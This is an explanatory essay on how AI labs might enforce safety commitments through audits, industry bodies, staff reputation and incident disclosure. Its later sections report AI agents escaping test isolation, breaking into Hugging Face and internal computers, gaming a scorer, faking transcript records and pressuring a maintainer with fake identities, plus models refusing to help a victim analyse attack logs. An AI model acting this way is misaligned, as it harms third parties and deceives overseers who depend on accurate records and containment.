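A promise without legal force can still bind people, as a diamond dealer's handshake did, if others punish those who break it. But the accord does not say who would declare that a company had broken it. It has no equivalent of the dealers' wall of photographs or the cotton trade's list of unpaid awards, and signatories have not promised to withhold anything from a company that ignores it.

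The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Regular meetings helped cotton merchants learn who had failed to deliver, and they might help labs learn who has broken a promise. Executives could at least ask each other awkward questions. But they would have to rely on their rivals' answers, whereas a cotton merchant had usually suffered the late delivery himself.

So far most of the pressure has come from the government. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force, and the companies agreed on their deadlines at a meeting with it two months after signing the accord. In October, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the task force had told labs to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The accord leaves open the possibility of turning its terms into law,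 so companies that meet the deadlines may be trying to avoid regulation rather than to protect their reputation among rivals. The threat of legislation can work well, but it weakens if the companies come to believe that no law will follow, and Trump has opposed new federal rules.

Even the signatories disagreed about how much the accord settled. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while the White House adviser David Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility". Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, rejected the whole approach, arguing that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between labs would reduce the risks.

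### Auditors chosen by the audited

Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticises a similar feature in recent bills that would license private organisations to certify AI developers. Developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that judge them, so a strict organisation could lose business to a more lenient one. One of these bills, the FRONTIER Act, would require the largest developers to hire licensed auditors who report to federal officials. Connecticut has already enacted a pilot scheme that allows up to five certifying organisations.

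An AI auditor's only customer is the company it examines, whereas the cotton industry's appeals board had to keep the trust of both merchants and mills.

Arbitrators and auditors also have different tasks. Arbitrators wait for a victim to bring a complaint and evidence. An auditor has to find a breach that may have no identifiable victim, in records the company controls. A weak auditor can therefore do more damage than a weak arbitrator, because probably nobody else will raise a breach the auditor misses.

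The accord's auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, whereas members of both cotton associations received the appeals board's opinions. If the auditors' findings stay with that committee, they may help honest directors, but rivals will learn nothing from them.

Labs could adopt the cotton merchants' solution without waiting for a law. They could pay into a common fund and let a panel assign an auditor to each company, so that no company could dismiss an auditor for being strict. They could agree that the auditor would tell the other signatories whether each control was working, without revealing trade secrets. Rivals would then have some basis for refusing to deal with a lab whose controls weren't working. The accord requires none of this, and a lab with weak controls would have good reason to resist it.

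AI Frontiers prefers mandatory liability insurance, because an insurer that misjudges a lab loses its own money. Thomas doubts that insurers alone would be enough. He notes that private insurers of nuclear plants jointly offer policies of only $500 million, less than the cover on a single airliner, and that cyber insurers struggled for decades to judge risks they could not see. Insurance also works only if someone can sue and collect. A lab that causes a catastrophe may owe far more than it owns, so it will tend to give too little weight to the worst outcomes.

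### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces his explanation that the company wanted at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend) and the security around its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff from making models more capable to projects such as alignment.

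Better security for model weights is partly a control on insiders, since staff as well as outsiders can steal them. The delay also sacrifices much of a lab's lead. Amodei wrote that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and six weeks would use up about half of a three-month lead. The delay is therefore better evidence of Anthropic's intentions than a signature on the accord, which required almost no sacrifice.

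*Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Anthropic wanted other companies to do the same. Within hours, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, published an essay, possibly in response. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that they proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. They did not announce a matching delay, and by early December no other lab was known to have done so, though little time had passed. OpenAI had also delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet. OpenAI was reacting to a failure of its own, so its delay is weak evidence that labs copy each other's restraint.

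A unilateral delay gives rivals little reason to follow. They could use the six weeks to catch up, and Anthropic threatened no response if they did. It could have promised to wait longer if others also waited and to resume if they did not, but it would then have had to know when its rivals were training.

Earlier slowdowns had the same weakness. In August 2026, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) observed that the race seemed to have paused, although no formal agreement required it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. Anthropic said at the time that some of its leaders and many of its staff had signed a letter calling for more coordination.

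The delay came a few months after Anthropic's retreat earlier in the year, when the company said that unilateral commitments made little sense. Slowing down alone is compatible with that view, because a company can choose restraint when circumstances allow while refusing to promise it for the future. But other labs cannot rely on a choice that Anthropic is free to reverse in January.

### The case for coordination

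Felstead argues that labs should coordinate directly. He describes the race as a collective action problem, much like the prisoner's dilemma that faced Anna and Ben. His suggestions include testing each other's models, sharing reports of accidents and near misses, pooling computing power for safety research, and agreeing to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold. He thinks labs that worked together like this would come to depend on each other's standards.

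Aviram thinks a new association needs to offer something its members would not want to lose, and such exchanges could also provide that. Members could later make access to accident reports and shared computing depend on passing an audit of insider controls. A lab might be unwilling to lose warnings about attacks on its own systems. But shutting it out could leave its weights less secure, increasing the risk the rule was meant to reduce. Withholding help with commercial matters would be safer, but labs cooperate less on those.

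Sharing near misses would also be difficult because a lab that reports a breach by its own staff gives rivals evidence against it. If they respond with a boycott, the lab will report less next time. The diamond dealers handled this by keeping a dispute secret as long as the loser paid. Labs could promise not to penalise a company that reports a problem and fixes it by an agreed date.

Felstead cites a more detailed scheme from *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses some of its work and notifies the other labs, which pause similar work until everyone has adequate precautions. Public pressure, a contract or a law could hold labs to this. In another version, a single auditor would test every participating lab's models. That auditor could compare labs and would not need to please any one of them.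 But since a failure at one lab would also pause work at the others, each would want its rivals to pass, and some might prefer not to look hard for faults.

Labs also risk breaking antitrust law if they punish a rival by jointly refusing to deal with it. Felstead warns that the mere possibility of an antitrust case may deter even useful cooperation.

### The case for a supervised industry body

Thomas thinks voluntary coordination will fail as long as a lab can profit by staying outside it. He proposes a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokers. More than 3,000 firms belong to it because they may not trade securities without joining. The firms fund it, and it can fine, suspend or permanently bar them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves its rules and hears appeals against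 its decisions.

For AI, Congress would create a supervising agency and require every lab above a certain size to join an industry body. The Frontier Model Forum could become that body, with a board of company representatives and independent directors. It would write rules on matters like testing and outside audits, and labs would fund it. If a lab released a model without completing the required tests, the body could suspend the model and fine the lab. The agency could go to court if the body failed to act.

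This would fix several weaknesses. A lab could no longer avoid the rules by declining to sign, an inspector could look at records that rivals never see, and punishing a lab would not require a competitor to give up a valuable customer. Thomas also expects the body to change its rules faster than Congress could, because minor changes would take effect immediately and the agency could reverse them later.

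Expulsion would be hard to use under this plan. An AI body might have only a dozen members, and barring one of the largest could disrupt thousands of businesses that use its models. The cotton trade had a similar problem with firms that others could not do without. A fine or a ban on one model would be easier to impose. Companies might also capture the body. Thomas accepts this risk but points out that they already influence policy through private lobbying, and that an agency could watch a dozen firms more closely than several thousand. FINRA's record is mixed, and it set up a whistleblower office only after Bernie Madoff's fraud.

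Others want some of the same features. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's AI lab, proposed a body to test frontier models across the industry, and Siegler reports that leaders of other labs endorsed the idea. Amodei's essay of 30 November contains a proposal closer to insider controls. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists principles for legislation, including a call for outside evaluators who work inside labs with access like an employee's. Such an evaluator might notice that a log had been switched off, which no rival lab could see from outside.

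A body like Thomas's would not be extralegal enforcement, because its power to exclude a lab would come from the state. Its members would still supply much of the expertise, as cotton merchants do when they arbitrate disputes whose outcome a court will enforce. FINRA also regulates the people who work at firms, which none of the labs' promises attempt. Its rules cover how firms supervise their employees and what records they keep, and individual brokers must register with it as well as their firms. It can therefore bar a person from the industry, so a broker who breaks the rules at one firm cannot just move to another.

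## Lab staff: whether a bad reputation follows a person to the next employer

When an American brokerage dismisses a broker, it has to tell FINRA why, and any firm that later hires the broker has to read the explanation. AI labs keep no shared record of this kind. An engineer fired for misusing a model can continue working in the field unless other labs hear about it and refuse to hire them.

Even a shared record of misconduct doesn't always stop a person from being rehired in the same industry. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied American financial advisers, whose disciplinary records anyone can look up. About half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, and 44% of those who lost their jobs had another one in the industry within a year.

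### How well lab researchers know each other

Too many people work on training frontier models for all of them to know one another. Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical workers, counted 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten companies in August 2026 (Nolan 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). That is about ten times the membership of the Diamond Dealers Club when Bernstein studied it.

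The Maghribi traders were also scattered and relied on a few people with links to several towns. Researchers who change employers create similar links between labs. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, who helped lead work on Google's Gemini models, left for OpenAI. Within a day John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting protein structures, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic, and two of his colleagues soon followed. Of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

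Staff also move in other directions. *Anthropic's 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists co-founders of OpenAI and xAI among Anthropic's recruits. In November TMTPost, a Chinese technology news site, reported that Cat Wu, who led product for Anthropic's coding tool, had joined OpenAI.

The table combines Zeki's figures with earlier ones from SignalFire, an investment firm, which Fortune (2025) reported.

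| Lab | Recent hires who stayed (2025) | Hires for each departure | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | 80% | 22 (2025) | 152% |
| **Google DeepMind** | 78% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |
| **OpenAI** | 67% | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |

The first column covers people hired over the previous two years. SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2026) does not update these figures for each lab, but it puts turnover among engineers at twelve large technology companies at about 9% a year, or roughly 17% over two years. Anthropic and DeepMind lost a slightly larger share of their recent hires, and OpenAI lost almost twice that share, although most of these hires had been there for less than two years. This rough comparison suggests that lab staff change jobs more often than most engineers. Anthropic's 22 hires for each departure mainly reflect how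 fast it is growing.

That growth makes the staff less close-knit. If Anthropic's technical staff grew by 152% over the past year, at least three in five arrived in that time. At OpenAI's rate, it would be about half. But many new lab staff already know people from earlier jobs, unlike Frank Ellis when he was a newcomer to Shasta County. Korbak, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, had worked at Anthropic. The other two, Wang and Balesni, had come from Britain's AI Security Institute and the safety research group Apollo Research.

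### More gossip, but more employers

When people move between labs, they bring knowledge of their former colleagues. A manager at Anthropic considering someone from DeepMind can probably find several of that person's former colleagues in the same building. This matters because formal references are often useless. Many American employers confirm only a former employee's job title and dates of employment, since a harsh reference can lead to a lawsuit.

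But the same moves show that a dismissed person can find work elsewhere. In the inequality, mobility raises *p*, the chance that others learn of a breach, and lowers *s*, the share of future dealings that the offender loses.

A boycott is hard to keep complete because one lab that disagrees, or badly needs the engineer, is enough to end it. Suppose a dismissed engineer could work at four other labs, and each has an 80% chance of refusing to hire someone with that record. If the labs decide independently, the engineer has a 59% chance of at least one offer. Even if each lab is 95% likely to refuse, the engineer has a 19% chance. Labs that hear the same gossip may reach the same conclusion, which would make a complete boycott more likely.

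Labs have strong reasons not to reject a top researcher on principle, because they would lose skills they value highly. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that competition for the very best researchers pushed their pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025.

In Greif's model, merchants avoid a known cheat because they would have to pay him more to keep him honest. A lab could similarly avoid someone who copied model weights from a previous employer, because that person might do it again. It has less reason to worry about a manager who switched off safety logging to release a model sooner. That breach put the public at risk but may have helped the employer, and a rival might even see the manager as effective. Labs therefore have a stronger self-interest in refusing to hire people who steal from their employers than in refusing to hire people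 who endanger the public.

Leading researchers may not need an employer. Nolan reports that David Silver, who left DeepMind after nearly 13 years, raised $1.1 billion for a start-up now valued at $5.1 billion. Investors might hesitate to back a founder with a bad reputation, but they are less likely than a lab to hear the gossip.

### Non-compete clauses and confidentiality agreements

California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters, voids nearly all agreements that stop an employee from joining a competitor. Fortune mentions rival labs using strict non-compete clauses, but these are useful mainly outside California. In London, for example, where DeepMind is based, courts will enforce reasonable ones.

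Employers can still sue a former employee for taking trade secrets. In August 2025 xAI sued an engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI, alleging that he had copied confidential files. A federal judge soon temporarily barred him from working on generative AI there. A boycott might not have kept him out of that work at all. But a court can intervene only if the employer knows about the alleged theft and wants to sue. A company is unlikely to sue its own executives for misusing its models.

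Confidentiality agreements also limit the kind of gossip that diamond dealers rely on. A researcher who warns a friend at another lab about a colleague's misuse of an unreleased model may have to reveal what the model can do, and could lose their job for it.

OpenAI used to ask departing staff to promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice in May 2024 after the press reported it. The next month, current and former staff of several labs signed a letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat reproduced. They asked labs to give up such agreements, set up an anonymous way to report risks, and not punish people who go public after other channels have failed.

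### Barret Zoph's return to OpenAI

The clearest recent test of whether an accusation follows a person came in January 2026. Barret Zoph had worked at OpenAI from 2022 until late 2024, when he left to help found Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up led by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati. On 14 January Murati announced that Zoph was leaving. OpenAI confirmed less than an hour later that it had hired him and two of his colleagues (Çıtak, 2026, *OpenAI rehires top talent as Murati’s $12B startup loses co-founders*).

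The two companies explained Zoph's departure differently. Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, cite a report that Murati told her staff she had dismissed Zoph for "unethical conduct". Fidji Simo, then a senior executive at OpenAI, told her staff that Zoph had informed Murati on the Monday that he was thinking of leaving, and that Murati fired him on the Wednesday. Simo wrote of the allegation, "We do not share these concerns."

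An unnamed source disputed this order of events, according to *Inside OpenAI's Raid on Thinking Machines Lab*, Briefly's summary of a Wired story. The source said the start-up's leaders believed Zoph had committed serious misconduct the previous year, and that Murati dismissed him before she knew he was going to OpenAI. Zoph and both companies did not respond on the record to Kahn and Goldman.

Outsiders cannot tell whether the allegation was true. If it was false, OpenAI was right to ignore it, since a reputation system should not punish innocent people. If it was true, a serious accusation did Zoph almost no harm. Murati had a motive to discredit someone who was leaving for a rival, and OpenAI had a motive to disbelieve her. OpenAI had also employed Zoph for about two years, so it could rely on its own knowledge of him. AI labs have no equivalent of the diamond dealers' arbitrators to settle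 such a dispute.

Competition can give a lab a reason to hire someone whom a rival has accused. A former OpenAI researcher suggested to Kahn and Goldman that Simo had seen a chance to hurt Thinking Machines' fundraising, because investors dislike it when founders leave. The researcher also thought that most who left did so for money. This is one person's speculation, but the motive is plausible and works against a boycott.

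Zoph's second spell at OpenAI lasted five months. He was running sales to businesses when he left in June, according to Fortune (2026). WinBuzzer's *Barret Zoph Leaves OpenAI Again After Five-Month Return* (2026) found no public reason for his departure and no proof that the earlier allegations caused it.

### Earlier dismissals over alleged leaks

In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner later said on a podcast that he had shared a document about preparing for advanced AI with three outside researchers, after removing anything sensitive. He also said OpenAI had earlier reprimanded him for sending board members a memo about the company's weak security. The blogger thezvi adds in *OpenAI #8* that Aschenbrenner had refused to sign a staff letter demanding the board's resignation. The blogger also warns that this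 is only one side of the story, though OpenAI had not responded more than a week later.

Aschenbrenner later started an investment fund, so his case does not show whether another lab would have hired him. The accusation did not keep Izmailov out of the industry, since he later worked at Anthropic. But OpenAI published no evidence against him, so Anthropic may have had good reason to discount the accusation.

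These cases could be misleading because they involve well-known researchers. If a lab quietly dismissed a junior engineer for misusing a model, and no other lab would hire that engineer, the public would probably never hear about it. The visible cases do show that an accusation by one lab is not enough to stop other labs from hiring a person whose skills they want.

### The three OpenAI safety researchers

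OpenAI dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate how OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

OpenAI said of the safety researchers it fired that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, 2026, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). The company told Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details. It also denied firing the researchers because of their safety concerns (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3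 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the safety group Redwood Research (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). A lab worried about leaks has an obvious reason to object to disappearing messages, but people also use them for ordinary privacy, and using them does not show that anyone shared a secret. The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company.

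They set out their account in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*). Each of them had a different explanation to give:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him, but did not put in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. Talking to METR was his job, he replied, and OpenAI was still writing its policies for such an investigation while it was under way.
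- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable, so that people can monitor it. He said that board members and senior executives knew about this work, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
- Wang said OpenAI gave her access to an executive's email for recruiting. She had asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it, but it did not. When she opened a sensitive email by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

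The three also denied leaking a story about a design that would make OpenAI's models harder to monitor. They pointed out that the story had undermined their own work.

Both accounts could be partly true, since a person can break a rule on sensitive information while doing useful safety work. The rule helps guard against theft by insiders, because if every employee could decide which secrets to share with outsiders, a thief could easily pose as a whistleblower. The dismissals might therefore show a lab enforcing its controls, even against respected staff. But unless other employees know which rule each dismissed person broke, they cannot tell whether OpenAI punished carelessness with secrets or unwelcome contact with outsiders.

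That uncertainty can silence people whatever OpenAI's motive was. Korbak and colleagues wrote that if conduct that was normal a month earlier now leads to dismissal, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". They have a stake in the matter, but their prediction is reasonable. Someone who notices a colleague misusing a model gains little personally by reporting it, so even a small risk of dismissal may keep them quiet. If Wang's account is accurate, people would also be discouraged from admitting their own accidental breaches, which a lab needs to know about to fix its controls.

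Outside contacts matter more when managers do not act on internal warnings. The New York Times reported that, months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Twenty House Democrats cited this reporting in a letter of 29 October, which Constantin describes.

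The lawmakers asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to promise not to fire staff who share safety information. OpenAI could also protect its secrets without frightening people who want to report a problem. Korbak and colleagues asked the company to set out how employees may work with outside safety groups, with the kind of clarity that the cotton trade's bright-line rules had. An independent panel could hear disputed dismissals in private, as the diamond dealers' arbitrators do, and its findings would be more believable than either side's account.

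The dismissals may also have given the three researchers two reputations, like the trader Skynner in Kadens's study. An employer who believes OpenAI will think they cannot keep secrets. One who believes the researchers will think they put safety ahead of their jobs, and might hire them because they were dismissed. This disagreement would protect honest whistleblowers, but it could also protect someone who had misused a model and claimed the accusation was retaliation.

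### What staff have achieved together

Lab staff have had more success influencing their employers' public policies than disciplining one another. More than 1,000 people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition, which called for labs to coordinate the speed of AI development. Korbak and colleagues report that 394 of the signatories were from OpenAI.

Curi describes several changes at OpenAI that staff say they helped bring about. The company moved from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers, and backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an independent auditing bill in California. Its president, Greg Brockman, cancelled plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. An OpenAI spokesperson instead attributed the policy changes to how quickly the company's technology was advancing. Public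 anger about AI and the summer's safety incidents were also pushing executives in the same direction, so it is hard to say how much the staff contributed.

The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in 2026 and publicly attacked its safety practices. Several colleagues endorsed his concerns, even though they still worked there and had more to lose than he did. Curi also reports that researchers complicated Anthropic's attempt to reach a deal with the Pentagon that year.

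This power comes from the scarcity of top researchers, which also weakens a boycott. A lab cannot easily replace them, and they could move to a rival within weeks, so executives have to take their objections seriously. An investor in OpenAI told Curi that AI chief executives must prioritise safety and accept regulation to keep top researchers. But the power is unequal, as it was among the Maghribi traders. A new engineer who depends on the lab for a salary or a visa takes a much bigger risk by criticising it on social media than a famous scientist, who can expect to keep the job.

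Staff can also use their power to protect a leader. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated him. This was the letter that Aschenbrenner refused to sign. Altman was back within five days. The employees had seen little evidence for the board's accusation and may have been right to reject it. They also owned shares that would have lost much of their value if the company had collapsed. Staff might react the same way if a board removed a chief executive for secretly misusing a model but could not reveal the evidence because it was confidential.

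### Secret misuse by a colleague

The petition, the political donation and Coxon's complaints concerned matters that staff could discuss openly, but perhaps only two or three people will notice secret misuse. Suppose an engineer sees that an executive has been using an unreleased model with logging turned off. The engineer cannot collect a thousand signatures without first revealing the incident, and may not know whether a committee approved the executive's work.

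The engineer could report it to a manager, tell an outside evaluator, or leave. The manager may answer to the executive, and after the October dismissals the engineer may be unsure whether speaking to an evaluator is allowed. Leaving is the safest choice, since another lab will probably offer a job. But if the engineer doesn't say why they left, the executive's reputation stays the same, and one fewer person at the lab has seen what happened.

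Enforcement has better prospects if the offender is an ordinary employee. A colleague can report the misuse to an employer that wants to stop it, and which can cut off the offender's access the same day. Dismissal may be a serious penalty even if it doesn't end the person's career. A future employer could learn more by asking former colleagues whether they would give that person access to model weights. Labs could agree to ask this before hiring for the most sensitive jobs, but they would still need a fair way to handle the answers, because a rumour like the one about Abun ben Sadaqa could do lasting harm to an innocent person.

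## The July 2026 agent break-ins: how misconduct inside labs becomes known

Nobody can punish misuse by insiders without hearing about it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. An agent is a model that works through long tasks on its own by running commands and using other software. The case shows how news of a serious event inside a lab reaches outsiders. OpenAI had to notice what was happening on its own computers, work out what was responsible and decide whom to tell. Because the break-in was carried out by agents rather than staff, the case cannot show how colleagues or rivals would treat a guilty engineer.

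The *p* in the inequality depends on all three steps. If each has a 50% chance of happening, outsiders learn of only one breach in eight.

### From the break-in to the public reports

OpenAI had reduced the agents' safeguards to test how well they could hack, and had tried to keep them off the open internet. The agents got out, and between 11 and 13 July they entered Hugging Face's systems and took credentials and private data.

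Hugging Face was the first to notice a break-in. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that automated monitoring had flagged an intruder that appeared to be an autonomous AI system. The company had told the police but did not know whose model it was.

OpenAI didn't know at first that its agents were responsible either. According to its August report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool picked up strange activity on OpenAI's research computers. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation, so the two companies could match their evidence.

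| Date in 2026 | Event | What outsiders learned |
|---|---|---|
| **From May** | Agents in training leave each other unauthorised messages | Nothing |
| **11–13 July** | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects an intruder |
| **16 July** | Hugging Face publishes its notice | An unidentified AI system broke in |
| **19 July** | Agents take control of some of OpenAI's research computers | Nothing |
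| **20 July** | OpenAI finds the link and contacts Hugging Face | Hugging Face learns whose agents they probably were |
| **21 July** | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | Rivals and the public learn the same |
| **5 August** | OpenAI staff speak at Black Hat, a security conference | The messages began in May, and agents also attacked OpenAI's own systems |
| **26 August** | OpenAI and METR publish reports | Most of the details |

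OpenAI's first account made its monitoring sound better than it was. In the July announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The claim is defensible because its staff did find the evidence that tied the agents to Hugging Face. But the August report shows that the alert concerned a separate event, six days after the break-in at Hugging Face had ended and three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed it.

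OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, describes several warning signs that the company missed or did not act on.

OpenAI told Hugging Face the day it found out and told the public the next day. Staying silent would have been a large risk. Hugging Face had hired forensic specialists and already had the name of the server, so it might well have traced the agents without OpenAI's help.

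### The attack on OpenAI's own computers

The 19 July incident harmed nobody outside OpenAI who could have made it public. Agents gained control of part of OpenAI's research computing system. In a separate test, a different unreleased model regained administrator privileges by using material that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI says these actions played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face.

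Agents had been attacking OpenAI's internal systems since 9 July, ten days before an alert prompted a response. After that response, the public waited 17 days for the talk at Black Hat and 38 days for a full account. Hugging Face's customers, by contrast, heard about the break-in there within five days of its start.

OpenAI deserves some credit for describing an embarrassing event that outsiders could not have discovered. But it did so during an investigation that was already public because of Hugging Face. If the agents had attacked only OpenAI's computers, the company would have faced much less pressure to tell anyone.

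### What METR added

OpenAI asked METR, the non-profit evaluator, to examine the agents' behaviour with help from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

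METR also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI had said that the agents were looking for the test's answers, but METR found that they had already worked out how to produce answers. Their recorded reasoning showed that they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating.

Some agents tried to falsify the records of what they had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that more than 7% of the transcripts contained faked output, but the fakes were small trials that were easy to spot. The investigators did not see any agent alter the original source of the transcripts. Records that users cannot edit would also help against human offenders, though an executive might be able to have the recording switched off.

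Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they could examine and could remove any non-public information from their report. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR took no payment, but it admits that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its decisions about wording and redactions. Investigators who depend on invitations have a reason to be gentle, as will the auditors that labs choose for themselves under the White House accord.

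More importantly for insider controls, METR did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how well the company had investigated itself, which employees had seen warning signs, or what their managers had done about those signs. Someone investigating a human offender would need to answer these questions. Journalists, not METR, reported that employees had warned executives about poor monitoring months earlier.

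### Incidents at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute

Anthropic's experience shows that a lab may not know what has happened on its own systems. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' computers during security tests. The tests were supposed to be cut off from the internet, but a configuration error left them connected. Anthropic found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and may have begun looking because of OpenAI's announcement nine days earlier.

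That search missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic said in September that it had found the transcripts in August, while collecting material for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The company responsible for a break-in with real victims therefore failed to notice it for about seven months, and discovered it partly because outsiders were about to look at the records.

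Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly stated that the internet they could reach was a simulation. After further tests, it concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured continuing the task. A company that discloses incidents within days is more likely to get the reasons wrong.

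The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had an incident of its own in late July. It gave several models a hacking exercise with internet access and some safeguards off. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

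AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its network on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and stopped the tests within about an hour. One of OpenAI's models was responsible for the other two actions, and OpenAI (2026) says AISI told it on 3 August. AISI published its account the next day. It had less to lose by publishing than a lab would, because it had no product to protect and part of its job is to warn others about such behaviour. But it had not built a way to monitor the tests as they ran, so it found the problem through general security monitoring.

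According to The Decoder, METR had already documented dozens of similar incidents across all the major AI companies and wanted the companies to log them systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst. Most outsiders learn of such incidents only when a lab, a tester or a victim chooses to publish.

### Who made OpenAI pay

Other people in the industry responded mainly by asking questions. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had become chief scientist at Thinking Machines. Both wanted a much fuller account. OpenAI published a 37-page report a month later. The pressure may have helped, but OpenAI had already said it was reviewing the incident.

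There is no public sign that a rival withheld anything from OpenAI. Anthropic was in a poor position to lead a boycott after its own models had broken into other companies' systems. When several members of a group have broken the same rule, each has a reason to avoid a severe penalty.

Even Hugging Face, the victim, stayed on good terms with OpenAI. It had struggled to analyse the attack because commercial AI models refused to process the hacking commands in its records. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* reports that two of Anthropic's models refused, and that Hugging Face used a Chinese model instead. OpenAI then gave Hugging Face access to a programme that lets trusted defenders use OpenAI's models for security work, and Hugging Face's chief executive thanked OpenAI for collaborating. A small Maghribi trader who wanted future favours from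 a great merchant had a similar reason to forgive him.

The models in the test ran without safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, so customers had less cause to worry than the headlines suggested. Staff pressed for slower development, but OpenAI later dismissed two of the people who had helped investigate the break-in. The two sides dispute the reasons for the dismissals.

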